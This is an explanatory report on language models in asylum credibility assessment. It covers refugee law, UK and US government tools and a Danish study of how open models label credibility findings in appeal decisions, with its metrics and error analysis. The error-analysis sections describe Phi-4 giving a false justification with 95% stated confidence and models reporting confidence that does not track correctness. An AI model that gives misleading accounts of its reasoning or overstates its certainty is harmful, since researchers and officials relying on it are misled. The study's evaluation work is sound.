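# Language models and credibility in asylum cases: errors, costs and oversight

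## Asylum claims, credibility and what language models are asked to do

Asylum is the protection a state gives to someone from another country who would face persecution at home. Applicants tell an official what happened to them and what they fear. Few can prove much of what they say, so many cases depend on whether the official believes them, a judgment lawyers call the credibility assessment. Researchers now use language models, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT, to sort old decisions by whether the official believed the applicant, and the British government gives its asylum caseworkers one that summarises interviews.

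### The refugee definition and the ban on return

The legal test comes from the 1951 Convention relating to the Status of Refugees. It defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The person must also be unable or, because of that fear, unwilling to turn to their country for protection. The original text covered only fear that arose from events before 1951. A 1967 Protocol removed this date limit for the states that joined it.

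Whether someone qualifies as a refugee depends partly on the reason for their fear. UNHCR's *Handbook on Procedures and Criteria for Determining Refugee Status* (2019), the UN refugee agency's guidance for the officials who decide claims, gives the example of people who flee famine or natural disaster, who fall outside the definition unless they also fear persecution on one of the listed grounds. Under the same guidance, a person becomes a refugee on meeting the definition, before any official has looked at the case, and recognition only declares that existing status. Someone who meets the definition but is mistakenly refused is therefore still a refugee, but one without protection.

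This is also why the rule of non-refoulement applies before a claim has been decided. Article 33 of the Convention forbids states, with narrow exceptions, to return a refugee to a place where their life or freedom would be in danger on one of those grounds. Human rights treaties also ban return to torture and similar serious harm, whatever the motive. A state cannot tell at the border who is a refugee, so it can only follow the rule by examining claims before it removes people.

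### One claim, from interview to appeal

The Convention sets no procedure, and states have built quite different ones, but their outlines are similar enough to illustrate with one invented applicant. Daniel is a schoolteacher who says police in his country held him for nine days in March 2024 because he belonged to an opposition party. He has a party membership card but no passport.

Daniel tells a border officer that he wants asylum, and the officer passes the case to the authority that decides such claims. He fills in a questionnaire, but that is rarely enough for a decision, so an official interviews him through an interpreter about the party, the arrest, the cell, his release and his journey. In the United Kingdom, the transcript of such an interview can reach 50 pages or more, according to *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), a research note from the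 Home Office, the ministry that decides British claims. If parts of an applicant's account seem to conflict, UNHCR advises a further interview so that the applicant can explain.

The official then reads the transcript alongside any documents and country information (reports on conditions in Daniel's country) and writes a decision. The decision usually records which parts of the account the official accepted, which is called the credibility finding. It also records whether the accepted facts make Daniel a refugee.

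If the authority refuses his claim, he can appeal. Under UNHCR's guidance, he should have a reasonable time to appeal and be allowed to stay in the country meanwhile, but the guidance does not specify whether the appeal goes to a court, another administrative body or the same authority. Some appeal bodies hear the applicant afresh, while others look mainly for legal mistakes. The appeal normally ends in another written decision, and much of the research on credibility uses collections of such decisions.

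### Why testimony carries the case

Most people who flee persecution arrive with very little, and very often without identity papers. *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* (Vallorani, 2026) lists the usual reasons: people lose their papers on the way, someone confiscates or destroys them, or the state never issued any. Evidence of the persecution itself is even scarcer, since police who beat prisoners do not give them a record of it.

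Officials test an applicant's account by asking about things a truthful applicant ought to know. To check a claimed nationality, they may ask about the layout of the home village, local customs or the names of political institutions, and compare the answers with country information. This method is only partly reliable, because the applicant is answering in an unfamiliar place, often in a foreign language or through an interpreter, and a person with good reason to fear the police at home may not speak freely to any official. A vague or inconsistent answer can come from lying, but it can equally come from fear, bad interpreting or a poor memory for dates. UNHCR holds that even an untrue statement is not by itself a reason to refuse a claim.

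In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Refugee Status Determination?*, Kinchin and Mougouei (2022) note, citing a 2011 UNHCR study of Sweden, that a significant proportion of asylum refusals rest wholly or partly on adverse credibility findings. They call credibility assessment the most "multifaceted, inefficient, and uncertain element" of the process, which partly explains why software has begun to appear around it.

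### How much proof an applicant needs

In principle, the applicant bears the burden of proof, meaning the duty to prove the claim. Under UNHCR's guidance, the official shares the work of finding the facts and sometimes must look for evidence that the applicant could not provide.

The standard of proof, how sure the official has to be, is low compared with other courtrooms. In UNHCR's wording, the applicant has to establish "to a reasonable degree" that life in the country of origin has become intolerable for one of the Convention reasons, or would be so on return. The US Supreme Court reasoned in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) that a one-in-ten chance of persecution can be enough for a well-founded fear. States differ, and some apply more than one standard within a single case. The UK's Nationality and Borders Act 2022 required officials to decide on the balance of probabilities (more likely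 than not) whether the applicant has a protected characteristic and really fears persecution because of it. They then had to apply a lower standard, whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution on return.

Applicants can also receive the benefit of the doubt, but UNHCR attaches conditions. The applicant must have made a genuine effort to support the story, and the official must have obtained and checked all the available evidence and be satisfied of the applicant's general credibility. The statements must be coherent and plausible and must not contradict generally known facts. If these conditions are met, a gap in the evidence should not defeat the claim. Daniel has no record of his nine days in a cell, but if the rest of his account is credible, the official should accept that he was detained.

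The order of these steps gives the credibility finding extra weight. The benefit of the doubt exists for applicants who lack proof, but they get it only after the official has found them generally credible. An applicant whom the official disbelieves early on, perhaps over a date, therefore loses the benefit of the doubt for the other gaps in their evidence.

### Credibility and risk

Two separate judgments sit inside a decision like Daniel's, and much confusion about AI in this field starts with running them together.

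In a credibility assessment, an official decides whether they can accept the applicant's account of past and present facts. For example, an applicant named Daniel says that police held him for nine days over his politics. The official compares his account with his party card and with reports of arrests that month, and accepts that the detention happened.

In risk assessment, the official decides whether the accepted facts show a danger of persecution or serious harm on return. Since Daniel left, his party has won an election and taken over the interior ministry. The official believes everything Daniel said about 2024 but concludes that the police are unlikely to harm him now.

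Guidance for judges deliberately separates the assessment of credibility from the assessment of risk. Mackey's *Assessment of Credibility under the EU Qualifications Directive*, a slide presentation for refugee judges, sets out a nine-step structure. At step two, the "believability box", the judge decides which facts to accept, and only then moves on to the "risk box" at step four. ECRE, a European alliance of refugee organisations, similarly says that the credibility assessment determines which statements and evidence can go into the analysis of risk.

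Credibility and future risk are harder to separate in real cases than in theory. Officials use the same country reports to judge whether a past arrest is plausible and whether another is likely. Fear also complicates the separation. UNHCR reads "well-founded fear" as having a subjective element (the applicant is afraid) and an objective one (the situation justifies it), so officials must assess the sincerity of an emotion as well as the truth of events. Kinchin and Mougouei propose dropping the subjective element and deciding claims on objective risk. They argue that AI could benefit refugees only after that reform, because otherwise it would apply a test that humans already apply badly. They also note a view among lawyers that the Convention never required a subjective element.

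### What a language model does with a text

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions. The user supplies a written instruction, called a prompt, along with the text to work on, and the model generates a continuation one word or fragment at a time. It classifies and summarises text in the same way, with different instructions.

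In a classification task, the prompt lists categories and asks the model to choose one. For example, it might ask whether the credibility finding in an appeal decision is positive, negative or absent. If the decision says "The Board cannot accept the applicant's explanation of his arrest", the model is likely to continue with "negative", which becomes the decision's credibility label. A codebook, a set of written definitions like those human annotators use, gives rules for hard cases, such as when the Board believed half the story. Because the possible answers are few and fixed, a researcher can have experts label the same decisions and count how often the model disagrees with them.

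Summarising is a looser task because the model writes new sentences. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 briefing from the British digital-rights campaign Open Rights Group, argues that the UK tools can filter, reframe or leave out facts that matter because they generate text rather than retrieving it as a search engine would. If Daniel told his interviewer "nine days, maybe ten, there was no window", a summary might read "police held the applicant for ten days". That is fluent and nearly right, but it conflicts with the questionnaire, where he wrote nine, and omits the reason for his uncertainty. There is no short list of correct answers to check the summary against, so somebody has to go back to the transcript to catch the error.

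Unless someone connects the model to other sources, it works in both tasks only from the text it is given and the patterns it learned in training, so it cannot check whether there was a cell.

### Three uses to keep apart

Researchers can have a model label thousands of finished decisions to measure how often officials disbelieved applicants, or whether they disbelieved applicants of one nationality more often than another. Researchers have done this kind of labelling with a dataset of Danish decisions. The model reads the official's reasoning, and the correct label is whatever the official concluded, even if the official got the facts wrong. Because the cases are over, a wrong label distorts a statistic but doesn't affect anyone's claim, unless someone later bases policy on that statistic.

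Summarising or flagging material in a live case is a different task. The model processes the applicant's testimony or country reports, and the output goes to an official, who still has to decide the claim. The output should be faithful to the material. Errors can affect the applicant because the official may rely on the output or skip parts of the original material.

Another task is judging whether an applicant is truthful. The model would read the testimony and give a verdict or a score. The correct answer depends on what happened in, for example, a police station in another country, and the people deciding the claim usually do not know that. Labelling every finished decision perfectly would show only that a model can recognise disbelief when an official has written it down. Reaching the right conclusion from the interview is a different task, and there is hardly ever a known correct answer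 to score it against.

### Tools in use in late 2026

The two best-documented tools are British, and both support casework. Asylum Case Summarisation turns an interview transcript into a short document for the decision-maker. Asylum Policy Search is a chat-style assistant that finds and summarises the Home Office's own notes on countries of origin. According to Open Rights Group, which wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, they run on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The Home Office rolled out the search tool to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025, and the summarising tool followed in April 2026. The ministry holds that neither can replace any part of the decision. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament on 28 April, the minister Norris (2026) stated that decision-makers cannot use the summariser to decide a claim and must read all the evidence themselves. Two weeks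 earlier, Norris had described AI as providing "insightful information that further informs outcomes". The two statements are compatible, but in the second Norris conceded that the tools' output is meant to have some bearing on the result.

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles immigration applications, announced a vetting centre in Atlanta in December 2025. In *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Establishes New Center to Strengthen Immigration Screening* (2025), it promised to review pending and already approved applications with "state-of-the-art technologies, including artificial intelligence". It did not specify what the AI would do or mention judging asylum accounts.

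A second American tool works on material closer to testimony, the written narratives in humanitarian applications. *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Alma, a company that sells immigration services, describes the tool's entry in the government's list of its AI systems. The tool is a sentence-similarity model that compares the narratives and points officers to similar wording as a possible sign of fraud. It makes no determination, but similar wording can have innocent explanations, such as a shared lawyer or translator, and an officer who opens a file flagged for fraud does not start out neutral. An earlier system, Asylum Text Analytics, was also meant to assess fraud. The Department of Homeland Security had shut it down by the end of 2024, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Five Findings From an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's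 AI Inventory*.

EuroMeSCo's policy brief *The use of AI tools in asylum procedures* (2025) lists text-mining, forecasting and dialect recognition among the tools in use across EU member states, though use varies from state to state. Germany was the first European country to bring dialect recognition into asylum procedures. The applicant describes a picture in their native language over a special telephone, and the software compares the recording with stored voice samples and returns percentages for likely countries of origin. The software is a sound classifier, not a language model in the sense above, but it bears directly on credibility because a low percentage for the claimed country gives the official a reason to doubt the rest of the claim. German authorities have acknowledged a 15% margin of error. Vallorani adds that the origin of most of the voice databases is undisclosed, so outsiders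 cannot tell whether they cover the dialects of remote areas or minorities.

A news search in December 2026 found no government that lets a language model score an applicant's credibility. It returned only the two UK tools, which summarise and search. One search is weak evidence, and governments have been slow to disclose what they run. Tech Policy Press reported that the public did not know before December 2024 that the Department of Homeland Security had almost 200 uses of AI. Open Rights Group reported in October 2026 that the two UK tools were still missing from the UK government's register of algorithms.

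## How a language model labels the credibility finding in a decision

In *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions*, Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues (2026) had experts label a sample of appeal decisions by whether the officials believed the applicant. They then counted how often freely downloadable language models gave the same label.

The decisions come from the Refugee Appeals Board. When the Danish Immigration Service refuses a claim, the case goes to the Board automatically, and the Board's decision is final. The Board publishes summaries of many of its decisions on its website. The summaries average about 600 words and describe the applicant's background and reasons for seeking asylum, then explain why the Board upheld the refusal, reversed it or sent the case back.

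Researchers used to read these summaries by hand, which kept their samples small. The University of Copenhagen's *How asylum seeker credibility is assessed by authorities* describes one such analysis, which found that the decisions depended on whether the authorities had identified inconsistencies in the data about the applicant.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had little earlier computational work to build on. They knew of only one other public, annotated collection of refugee texts, an English-language dataset from 2023 called AsyLex. Outside asylum law, Habba, Keydar and colleagues (*The Perfect Victim*, 2023) trained a Hebrew model to label how Israeli judges rated complainants' credibility in sexual-offence verdicts. It got 77% of the broad labels right, compared with 73% for the average human annotator.

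### The sample and the codebook

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues downloaded 10,817 decisions dated 2004 to 2025. Two experts on Danish refugee law drew 273 of them and divided these into a validation set and a test set. The validation set has 73 cases, with four from each year between 2004 and 2021 and a difficult one from 2025. The team used it to develop the codebook and later to choose the best models and prompts. The test set has 200 cases from the whole period. The team held it back so that the final scores would come from decisions not used to make those choices.

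The experts went through the validation cases together and revised the codebook until they agreed on every one. They settled on three labels:

- **Positive:** the Board accepts the core of the applicant's account as true, even if it doubts some details.
- **Negative:** the Board rejects the core of the account, even if it accepts some details.
- **Absent:** the Board does not decide whether the account is true. It may go straight to the risk on return, or reason that the claim would fail even if everything the applicant said were true.

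The "even if" cases are easy to mislabel. The Board uses the Danish phrase *lægges til grund* (roughly "is taken as the basis") when it accepts something as fact. With *ikke* (not) before it, the phrase signals disbelief, and after *uanset om* (regardless of whether) it signals that the Board has left the question open. A simple keyword search for the phrase would therefore confuse the three labels.

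The Board does not always state whether it believed the applicant. In the shortest decision in the validation set, it gave protection to a young Somali woman who had lived in Yemen since she was five. It did not comment on her credibility and wrote only that it "had to conclude" from the information in the case that she had never been to Somalia and had no family there. The experts labelled the credibility finding positive.

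They also rated their confidence separately on whether the decision contained a credibility finding and whether that finding was positive or negative. For the Somali case, they had medium confidence in the first answer and high confidence in the second. They were typically less confident about whether the Board had assessed credibility than about what it had concluded.

The two experts labelled the 200 test cases independently and disagreed on only 4. A third expert, who had not seen their answers, labelled those 4, and the majority label became the reference. In three of them, the first two experts had both reported high confidence, so some ambiguity remained even for the people who wrote the rules.

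In *Managing Fuzziness*, Bay-Jørgensen, Olsen and colleagues (2026) gave a model open-ended prompts to find out which signs of credibility Danish decision-makers rely on, grouped the results into categories and then applied these to their full dataset. This approach suits researchers who do not yet know what to count. RAB-Cred, the dataset from Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, instead starts from a fixed definition, so a model's answers can be marked right or wrong.

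### An applicant the Board believed and still refused

One of the validation cases illustrates the model's task. A Coptic Christian from Egypt told the Danish authorities that he was gay and that his father had threatened over the phone to cut him into pieces. He also described an old conflict with two men, one of whom had pulled a knife on him, and said he feared Egypt's intelligence service because he had sought asylum abroad.

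The Board upheld the refusal in October 2019. It began its reasoning by stating that it "finds the applicant's explanation credible", as the Immigration Service had done. It then considered what would happen if he went back, and decided that neither the general conditions for Copts nor those for gay people were enough for asylum. A majority of the Board also thought that he could live in Cairo, where he had stayed for about four years without trouble, and that he had not shown that his father would come looking for him.

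An annotator who follows the codebook checks whether the Board decided if the account was true. The Board accepted the account in that opening statement, and everything after it concerns future risk, so the label is positive. Both experts chose that label with high confidence.

Language models often got this case wrong when they had no examples to follow, probably because of the decision's wording. It has one short statement that the applicant is believed, followed by a long passage about what the applicant "has not established". A reader who misses the change of subject could easily take that passage, and the refusal at the end, as signs of disbelief.

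### What the prompts contained

Each prompt had a background part, which explained what a credibility assessment is, and a task part, which set out how the model should answer. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues wrote six versions of the background and five of the task, which gives 30 combinations. The instructions were in English and the decisions stayed in Danish.

The simplest background was none at all. The next version only gave the model a role, that of an experienced legal scholar who analyses Danish asylum cases. The other four kept this role and added expert knowledge:

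- the experts' codebook, word for word;
- a version that computer scientists had reorganised, with typical Danish phrases for each label;
- the reorganised version plus difficult cases, such as the "even if" construction;
- a separate explanation by the experts, which distinguishes belief from legal assessment and from neutral reporting. "The applicant has explained that..." is only reporting, for example, while "the Board finds the explanation credible" is a finding.

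The task part also varied. In the direct version, the model had to pick one of the three labels. Another version set the same task but first gave the model three solved cases, one for each label. One of these was the Egyptian decision, chosen because it was clear to the experts but difficult for the models.

A two-step version followed the experts' procedure. The model first had to say whether the decision contained a credibility assessment and, if it answered yes, whether the assessment was positive or negative. For the Egyptian case, the right answers are "yes" and "positive".

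The remaining two versions had the model write out its reasoning before it chose a label. In one, the prompt told it to think step by step. In the other, the model had to make a preliminary judgment, criticise it, confirm a final answer and state its confidence as a percentage.

For most models, the software allowed only valid labels as the final answer. Five models did not fully support this, so a small program searched their replies for a label. When it found none in a reply to the direct question, it logged a warning and recorded "negative". If rare, this default would hardly affect a research statistic, but an auditor of a live system would need to know about it because it records a technical failure as a negative credibility finding.

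### Macro F1 and Cohen's kappa

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of decisions that the model labels correctly. It can mislead when some labels are more common than others. In the validation set, the experts found a credibility assessment in more than three-quarters of cases, and negative assessments outnumbered positive ones. The study therefore relies mainly on macro F1. It uses Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between annotators.

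Both are easy to work out by hand. Suppose a model labels 20 invented decisions, with these results:

| Experts' label | Model: negative | Model: positive | Model: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (10 cases) | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive (6 cases) | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Absent (4 cases) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The model is right in 16 cases out of 20, so its accuracy is 80%.

F1 is calculated for one label at a time. It counts the correct uses of the label, the false alarms (the model used the label wrongly) and the misses (the model should have used it but did not):

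F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

For "absent", the model has two correct answers, no false alarms and two misses, so F1 is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The same formula gives 0.83 for "positive" and 0.82 for "negative". Macro F1 is the average of the three, 0.77. It is lower than the accuracy because the four "absent" cases, on which the model scored lowest, count as much as the ten negative ones. A model that labelled every decision negative would have an accuracy of 50% but a macro F1 of 0.22.

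Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky agreement. In the table, the experts use "negative" for 50% of the cases and the model uses it for 60%. If both handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on "negative" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases. The same sum gives 9% for "positive" and 2% for "absent", so chance alone would produce 41% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the two actually covered:

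kappa = (0.80 − 0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.41) = 0.66

The two Danish experts agreed in 196 of 200 test cases (98%). By chance, they would have agreed in a little under 40%. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.97, close to perfect.

The two annotators had written the codebook together and practised on 73 cases until they no longer disagreed. Their score shows that trained annotators can apply the rules consistently. Two other refugee lawyers who used the same codebook without practising together might well agree less often.

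### What the models achieved

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 21 models with all 30 prompts on the validation set, leaving out the three decisions used as solved examples. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. They had between 3 and 35 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The parameter count is a rough measure of a model's size.

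Expert knowledge in the prompt helped, but the benefit differed a lot between models. The study describes this gain in words, without giving an average. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the largest models, scored more than 83% with the direct question and no explanation of credibility. Its best score with any prompt was no higher than about 85%, so the definitions can have added only a couple of points. Other models depended far more on the wording. Gemma-3-27B's scores varied by more than 54 points between its best and worst prompts.

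The versions that computer scientists reorganised from the codebook with the experts' feedback gave the most consistent results and did better than the texts the experts wrote alone. Adding the list of difficult cases helped some models but made no difference on average. Asking for step-by-step reasoning worked better than asking the question directly only when the background lacked a proper definition, which suggests that a good explanation of the task provides most of the benefit that reasoning would.

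No prompt was best for every model. The two-step format gave Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the highest validation score, 90.5%, but made the Gemma models score much lower. Phi-4's result was surprising because it is less than half the size of the largest models in the study, and Microsoft warns that it is not meant for use in languages other than English.

For the final test, the team picked the five models with the best average over their three strongest prompts. That made 15 combinations of model and prompt, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran on the 200 unseen decisions:

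| Model | Parameters | Macro F1 over three prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 93.2–94.7% | 93.0–94.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 24 billion | 90.9–92.5% | 91.5–92.5% |
| Ministral-3 | 14 billion | 89.1–91.6% | 90.0–92.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 88.0–88.7% | 89.0–90.5% |
| Gemma-3 | 27 billion | 84.4–89.9% | 86.5–91.5% |

The best combination was Phi-4 with the reorganised codebook, the difficult cases and the self-criticism format. It labelled 189 of the 200 decisions correctly. The weakest, a Gemma combination, labelled 173 correctly. For comparison, a rule that assigns the label based on the outcome of the case has a macro F1 of 53%.

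The models did well but did not match the experts. Each expert differed from the final reference label in two cases, while the best model differed in 11. This comparison somewhat favours the experts, because their votes determined that label.

The models are much faster, taking between a tenth of a second and two minutes to label one decision, depending on the model and prompt. At two minutes each, one computer would need about 15 days to label all 10,817 decisions. If the best model's error rate of 5.5% held for the whole collection, that model would mislabel almost 600 decisions. How much these errors would distort a study depends on which decisions are mislabelled.

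### How far the scores can be trusted

The test set has only 200 cases, so a measured accuracy of 94.5% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 90% and 97%. The ranking of models two or three points apart could therefore easily change with another sample.

All 15 combinations also scored higher on the test set than on the validation set. This is unusual because the team had chosen them for their high validation scores, and combinations chosen that way normally score a little lower on new cases. The test cases were probably somewhat easier, and a different set of 200 might have produced lower scores.

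Humblot-Renaux and colleagues did not test closed models such as GPT-4o or Claude, because researchers who handle sensitive case files often need a model that runs on their own machines. They warn against reading their scores as an upper limit. Researchers now use much stronger models for similar work. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (Rehaag, 2026) used Claude Fable 5 and a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters to label the timing, grounds and outcome of claims in Canadian refugee decisions, but not credibility. Models like these would probably make fewer mistakes on the Danish texts, but the experts would still disagree about the right label in some cases.

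The Board publishes only some of its decisions. It describes them as representative of its practice for each country, but outsiders do not know how it chooses them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared the published cases with the Board's yearly statistics and found them broadly similar. The published cases slightly over-represented reversed refusals before 2015 and applicants from the Middle East throughout the period. Even perfect labels would therefore show only how often the Board disbelieved applicants in its published decisions, and the rate across all its cases could be different.

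### What the labels may be used for

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues restrict the labels to research on whether and how decision-makers assess credibility. They state that nobody should use the labels to judge whether an applicant's claims are credible or true, or to automate decisions. To get the data through their *RAB-Cred* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, people have to name their institution and describe how they intend to use it.

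The University of Copenhagen's *XAI-CRED* describes the project that funded the study as a programme, running from 2025 to 2029, to develop AI whose workings people can understand and to improve decision-making in asylum procedures. University Post, the university's newspaper, reported that lawyers and caseworkers in Denmark would "soon be able to use AI" when they decide asylum cases. The same programme therefore covers both the study of past decisions and support for new ones. This is consistent with the restriction on the dataset, since the project could build such a tool on other data and test it separately.

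The restriction controls access only to the experts' labels. The prompts are in the published paper and the decisions are on the Board's website, so anyone with a suitable computer could rebuild the labeller and give it an interview transcript instead of a decision. The only correct label would then be "absent", because no official has made a finding yet. If the model labelled the transcript "negative" anyway, the result would look the same as a label for a real decision.

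## Labelling errors that an average score hides

The best combination of model and prompt mislabelled 11 of the 200 Danish test decisions. Accuracy and macro F1 give the same weight to all errors of the same kind. But a plain misreading is more worrying than a label experts could disagree about, and errors concentrated in one nationality damage a study more than errors spread evenly across nationalities.

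### The errors that survived a vote

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared their 15 finalists, five models with three prompts each, decision by decision. All 15 gave the correct label in 144 of the 200 cases. In the other 56, at least one was wrong, but usually only a minority. The most common label among the 15 matched the experts' label in 192 cases (96%), only three more than the best single combination got right. Taking the most common label corrects errors made by a few combinations but not those that most of them share.

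One of the two experts who had labelled the test set then graded the eight remaining errors. The expert graded four as acceptable, meaning that they had hesitated over the same label or now doubted their own choice. Two were graded understandable, meaning that the error was mild but a colleague who knew the codebook would not have made it. The other two were graded unacceptable, meaning that the error was serious enough to call for a better model or prompt. These grades are one person's opinion, and that person knew which label the models had chosen.

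More than half of the eight errors confused positive with negative, which reverses the Board's conclusion. The experts had found this the easier distinction.

Each of the 15 combinations made at least one unacceptable error, and each reported a credibility finding at least once where the experts saw none. Some combinations never missed a finding that was there, so a study that relied on one of them would overstate how often the Board assesses credibility.

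The models did worst on decisions that the experts were also unsure about. Whenever fewer than three-quarters of the combinations got a decision right, at least one expert had reported low or medium confidence in the label. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates errors caused by ambiguity in the task from errors specific to a model. Better training may reduce the model-specific errors, but even a stronger model will have to guess when the codebook allows two answers. The two decisions that the models most often got wrong are ambiguous in this way.

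### Case 4317: a mother's credibility attached to her son

In November 2018, the Board upheld the refusal of a man who described himself as an unregistered Bidoon, a member of Kuwait's stateless minority. He said the authorities had jailed his uncle after a demonstration in 2014 and later kept coming to the family home. He feared prison for leaving the country illegally.

The Board wrote almost nothing about the son's own testimony and instead copied in its decision on his mother, whom it had not believed. She could not name any street in her neighbourhood except her own, did not know where her father's grave was in relation to her home, and had given conflicting accounts of the authorities' visits. Because the son relied on the same grounds, the Board refused him by reference to her case.

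Both experts labelled the credibility finding absent, with low confidence. Fourteen of the 15 combinations labelled it negative. Phi-4, with its highest-scoring prompt, reported 95% confidence and cited "the applicant's limited knowledge of his home area" in its written reasoning. The mother, not the applicant, had shown limited knowledge. The mistake is easy to make because the passage copied into the decision calls her "the applicant", as she was in her own case.

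The expert who graded the errors called this one acceptable. The team had meant to ignore findings about relatives, but the expert reasoned that the Board had rejected the son because he shared a story it did not believe, so it arguably disbelieved him too. The expert was now inclined to think the original label was wrong.

The negative label is therefore defensible, but Phi-4's reason for it is false. The error would do little harm in a count of negative findings, but it would lead a study of why the Board disbelieves people to record that this man failed questions about his neighbourhood. The decision mentions such questions only in connection with his mother.

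### Case 919: a finding that the experts did not see

Case 919 concerns an Afghan man from the Hazara minority, born and raised in Iran. He came to Denmark alone as a minor in 2015. The Board refused him in 2018, reopened the case in 2022 after the Taliban took power, and granted him protection in January 2023. It reasoned that he had grown up as a Danish teenager and could not live in Afghanistan without attracting the Taliban's attention.

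Both experts labelled the finding absent, one with low and one with medium confidence. All 15 combinations labelled it positive. Phi-4 reported 90% confidence and cited the Board's statement that it had accepted the applicant's account of never having lived in Afghanistan. The Board had used *lægges til grund*, which usually marks an accepted fact.

The grading expert said the case had seemed to be about whether the man was "Western enough" to be in danger, which is a question of future risk. After rereading the passage about his upbringing in Iran, the expert thought that the passage on its own would count as a credibility assessment, and wondered whether "I as a human took one too many assumptions".

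If the experts changed both labels, Phi-4's best score would rise from 189 to 191 and the vote's from 192 to 194. But this review can only raise the scores, because it covers only decisions where the models and the experts disagreed. Nobody rechecked the decisions where they agreed, and some of those labels may be wrong too. Seeing the model's answer first may also sway the reviewer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own audit, where the form showed human labellers the model's verdict.

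### What a stated confidence of 95% is worth

A confidence figure is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the labels given with 95% confidence are correct. Two wrong labels, given with 90% and 95% confidence, do not prove that Phi-4 is badly calibrated. Even a well-calibrated model is wrong about once in 20 times at 95% confidence, and these two cases are in the paper because nearly every combination got them wrong. A proper test would compare confidence with correctness over all 200 decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave systematic analysis of the models' reasoning to later work.

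Research on other tasks gives little reason to trust these confidence figures. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, somewhat smaller than Phi-4, mostly report near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference in confidence between correct and incorrect answers. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that the models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If that pattern holds for asylum decisions, the confidence figure is least reliable on hard cases, where a researcher most needs a warning.

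Larger commercial models vary a lot. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum, and a right one adds almost nothing. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than guessing this way. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so high accuracy does not show that a model's stated confidence is reliable.

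In a task where a model compared stories, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found 92.8% agreement with human annotators when the model gave its confidence the top score of 5. At scores of 2 and 3, agreement was no better than chance. A researcher could keep only the most confident labels, but the paper warns that this would probably favour easier items. In asylum research, that could mean dropping many of the decisions in which the Board left credibility open.

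### Equal scores, different mistakes

Two annotators who each mislabel 11 of 200 decisions are both 94.5% accurate. They disagree on 22 decisions if they have no errors in common, and on none if they made the same errors. A reader cannot tell from the score which is the case.

In the Danish test, Phi-4 made 12 errors with one prompt and 11 with another, but the kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.91, which implies that roughly 11 decisions were labelled differently. The two experts differed on 4. Both prompts gave the same explanation of credibility, and only the format of the task changed, from two short questions to a written self-criticism.

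Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured this instability with a score from *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). For each decision, they calculated the share of all prompt pairs in which one prompt gave the right label and the other a wrong one. The score is the average of these shares over all decisions.

With three prompts there are three pairs. If the model is right with some prompts and wrong with others, exactly two of the three pairs differ, so that decision scores 2/3. All other decisions score 0. The number of unstable decisions among the 200 is therefore:

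unstable decisions = score × 200 ÷ (2/3) = score × 300

| Model | Correct labels with each prompt | Instability score | Unstable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 186, 188, 189 | 0.043 | 13 |
| Gemma-3 | 173, 179, 183 | 0.053 | 16 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 183, 185, 185 | 0.063 | 19 |
| Ministral-3 | 180, 182, 184 | 0.087 | 26 |
| Qwen3-30B | 178, 179, 181 | 0.110 | 33 |

Whether Qwen3 was right depended on the prompt in 33 decisions, more than for any other model. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so its best and worst prompts differ by only three correct decisions, and its totals look as steady as Phi-4's. Gemma's totals vary most, but whether it was right changed in only 16 decisions. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a score below 0.1 as robust, so Ministral counts as robust even with 26 unstable decisions. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but it is a lot for a study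 that compares small groups of applicants.

These changes had almost nothing to do with chance. The models always produced the most likely next word, so the same prompt should give the same label each time.

Changing either the prompt or the model can change individual labels, but the study concludes that changing the prompt causes more instability. To test this, the team gave one prompt to three models, and the paper reports two different results, 0.05 in the text and 0.110 in a caption. The lower figure fits the rest of the data. With that prompt, the three models' labels agreed at kappas of 0.90 to 0.94, while Qwen3's labels under three different prompts agreed at only 0.79 to 0.85. But the conclusion does not hold for every model. Mistral-Small's and Gemma's labels under another shared prompt agreed at 0.86, which is lower than the agreement between Phi-4's labels under any two of its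 prompts.

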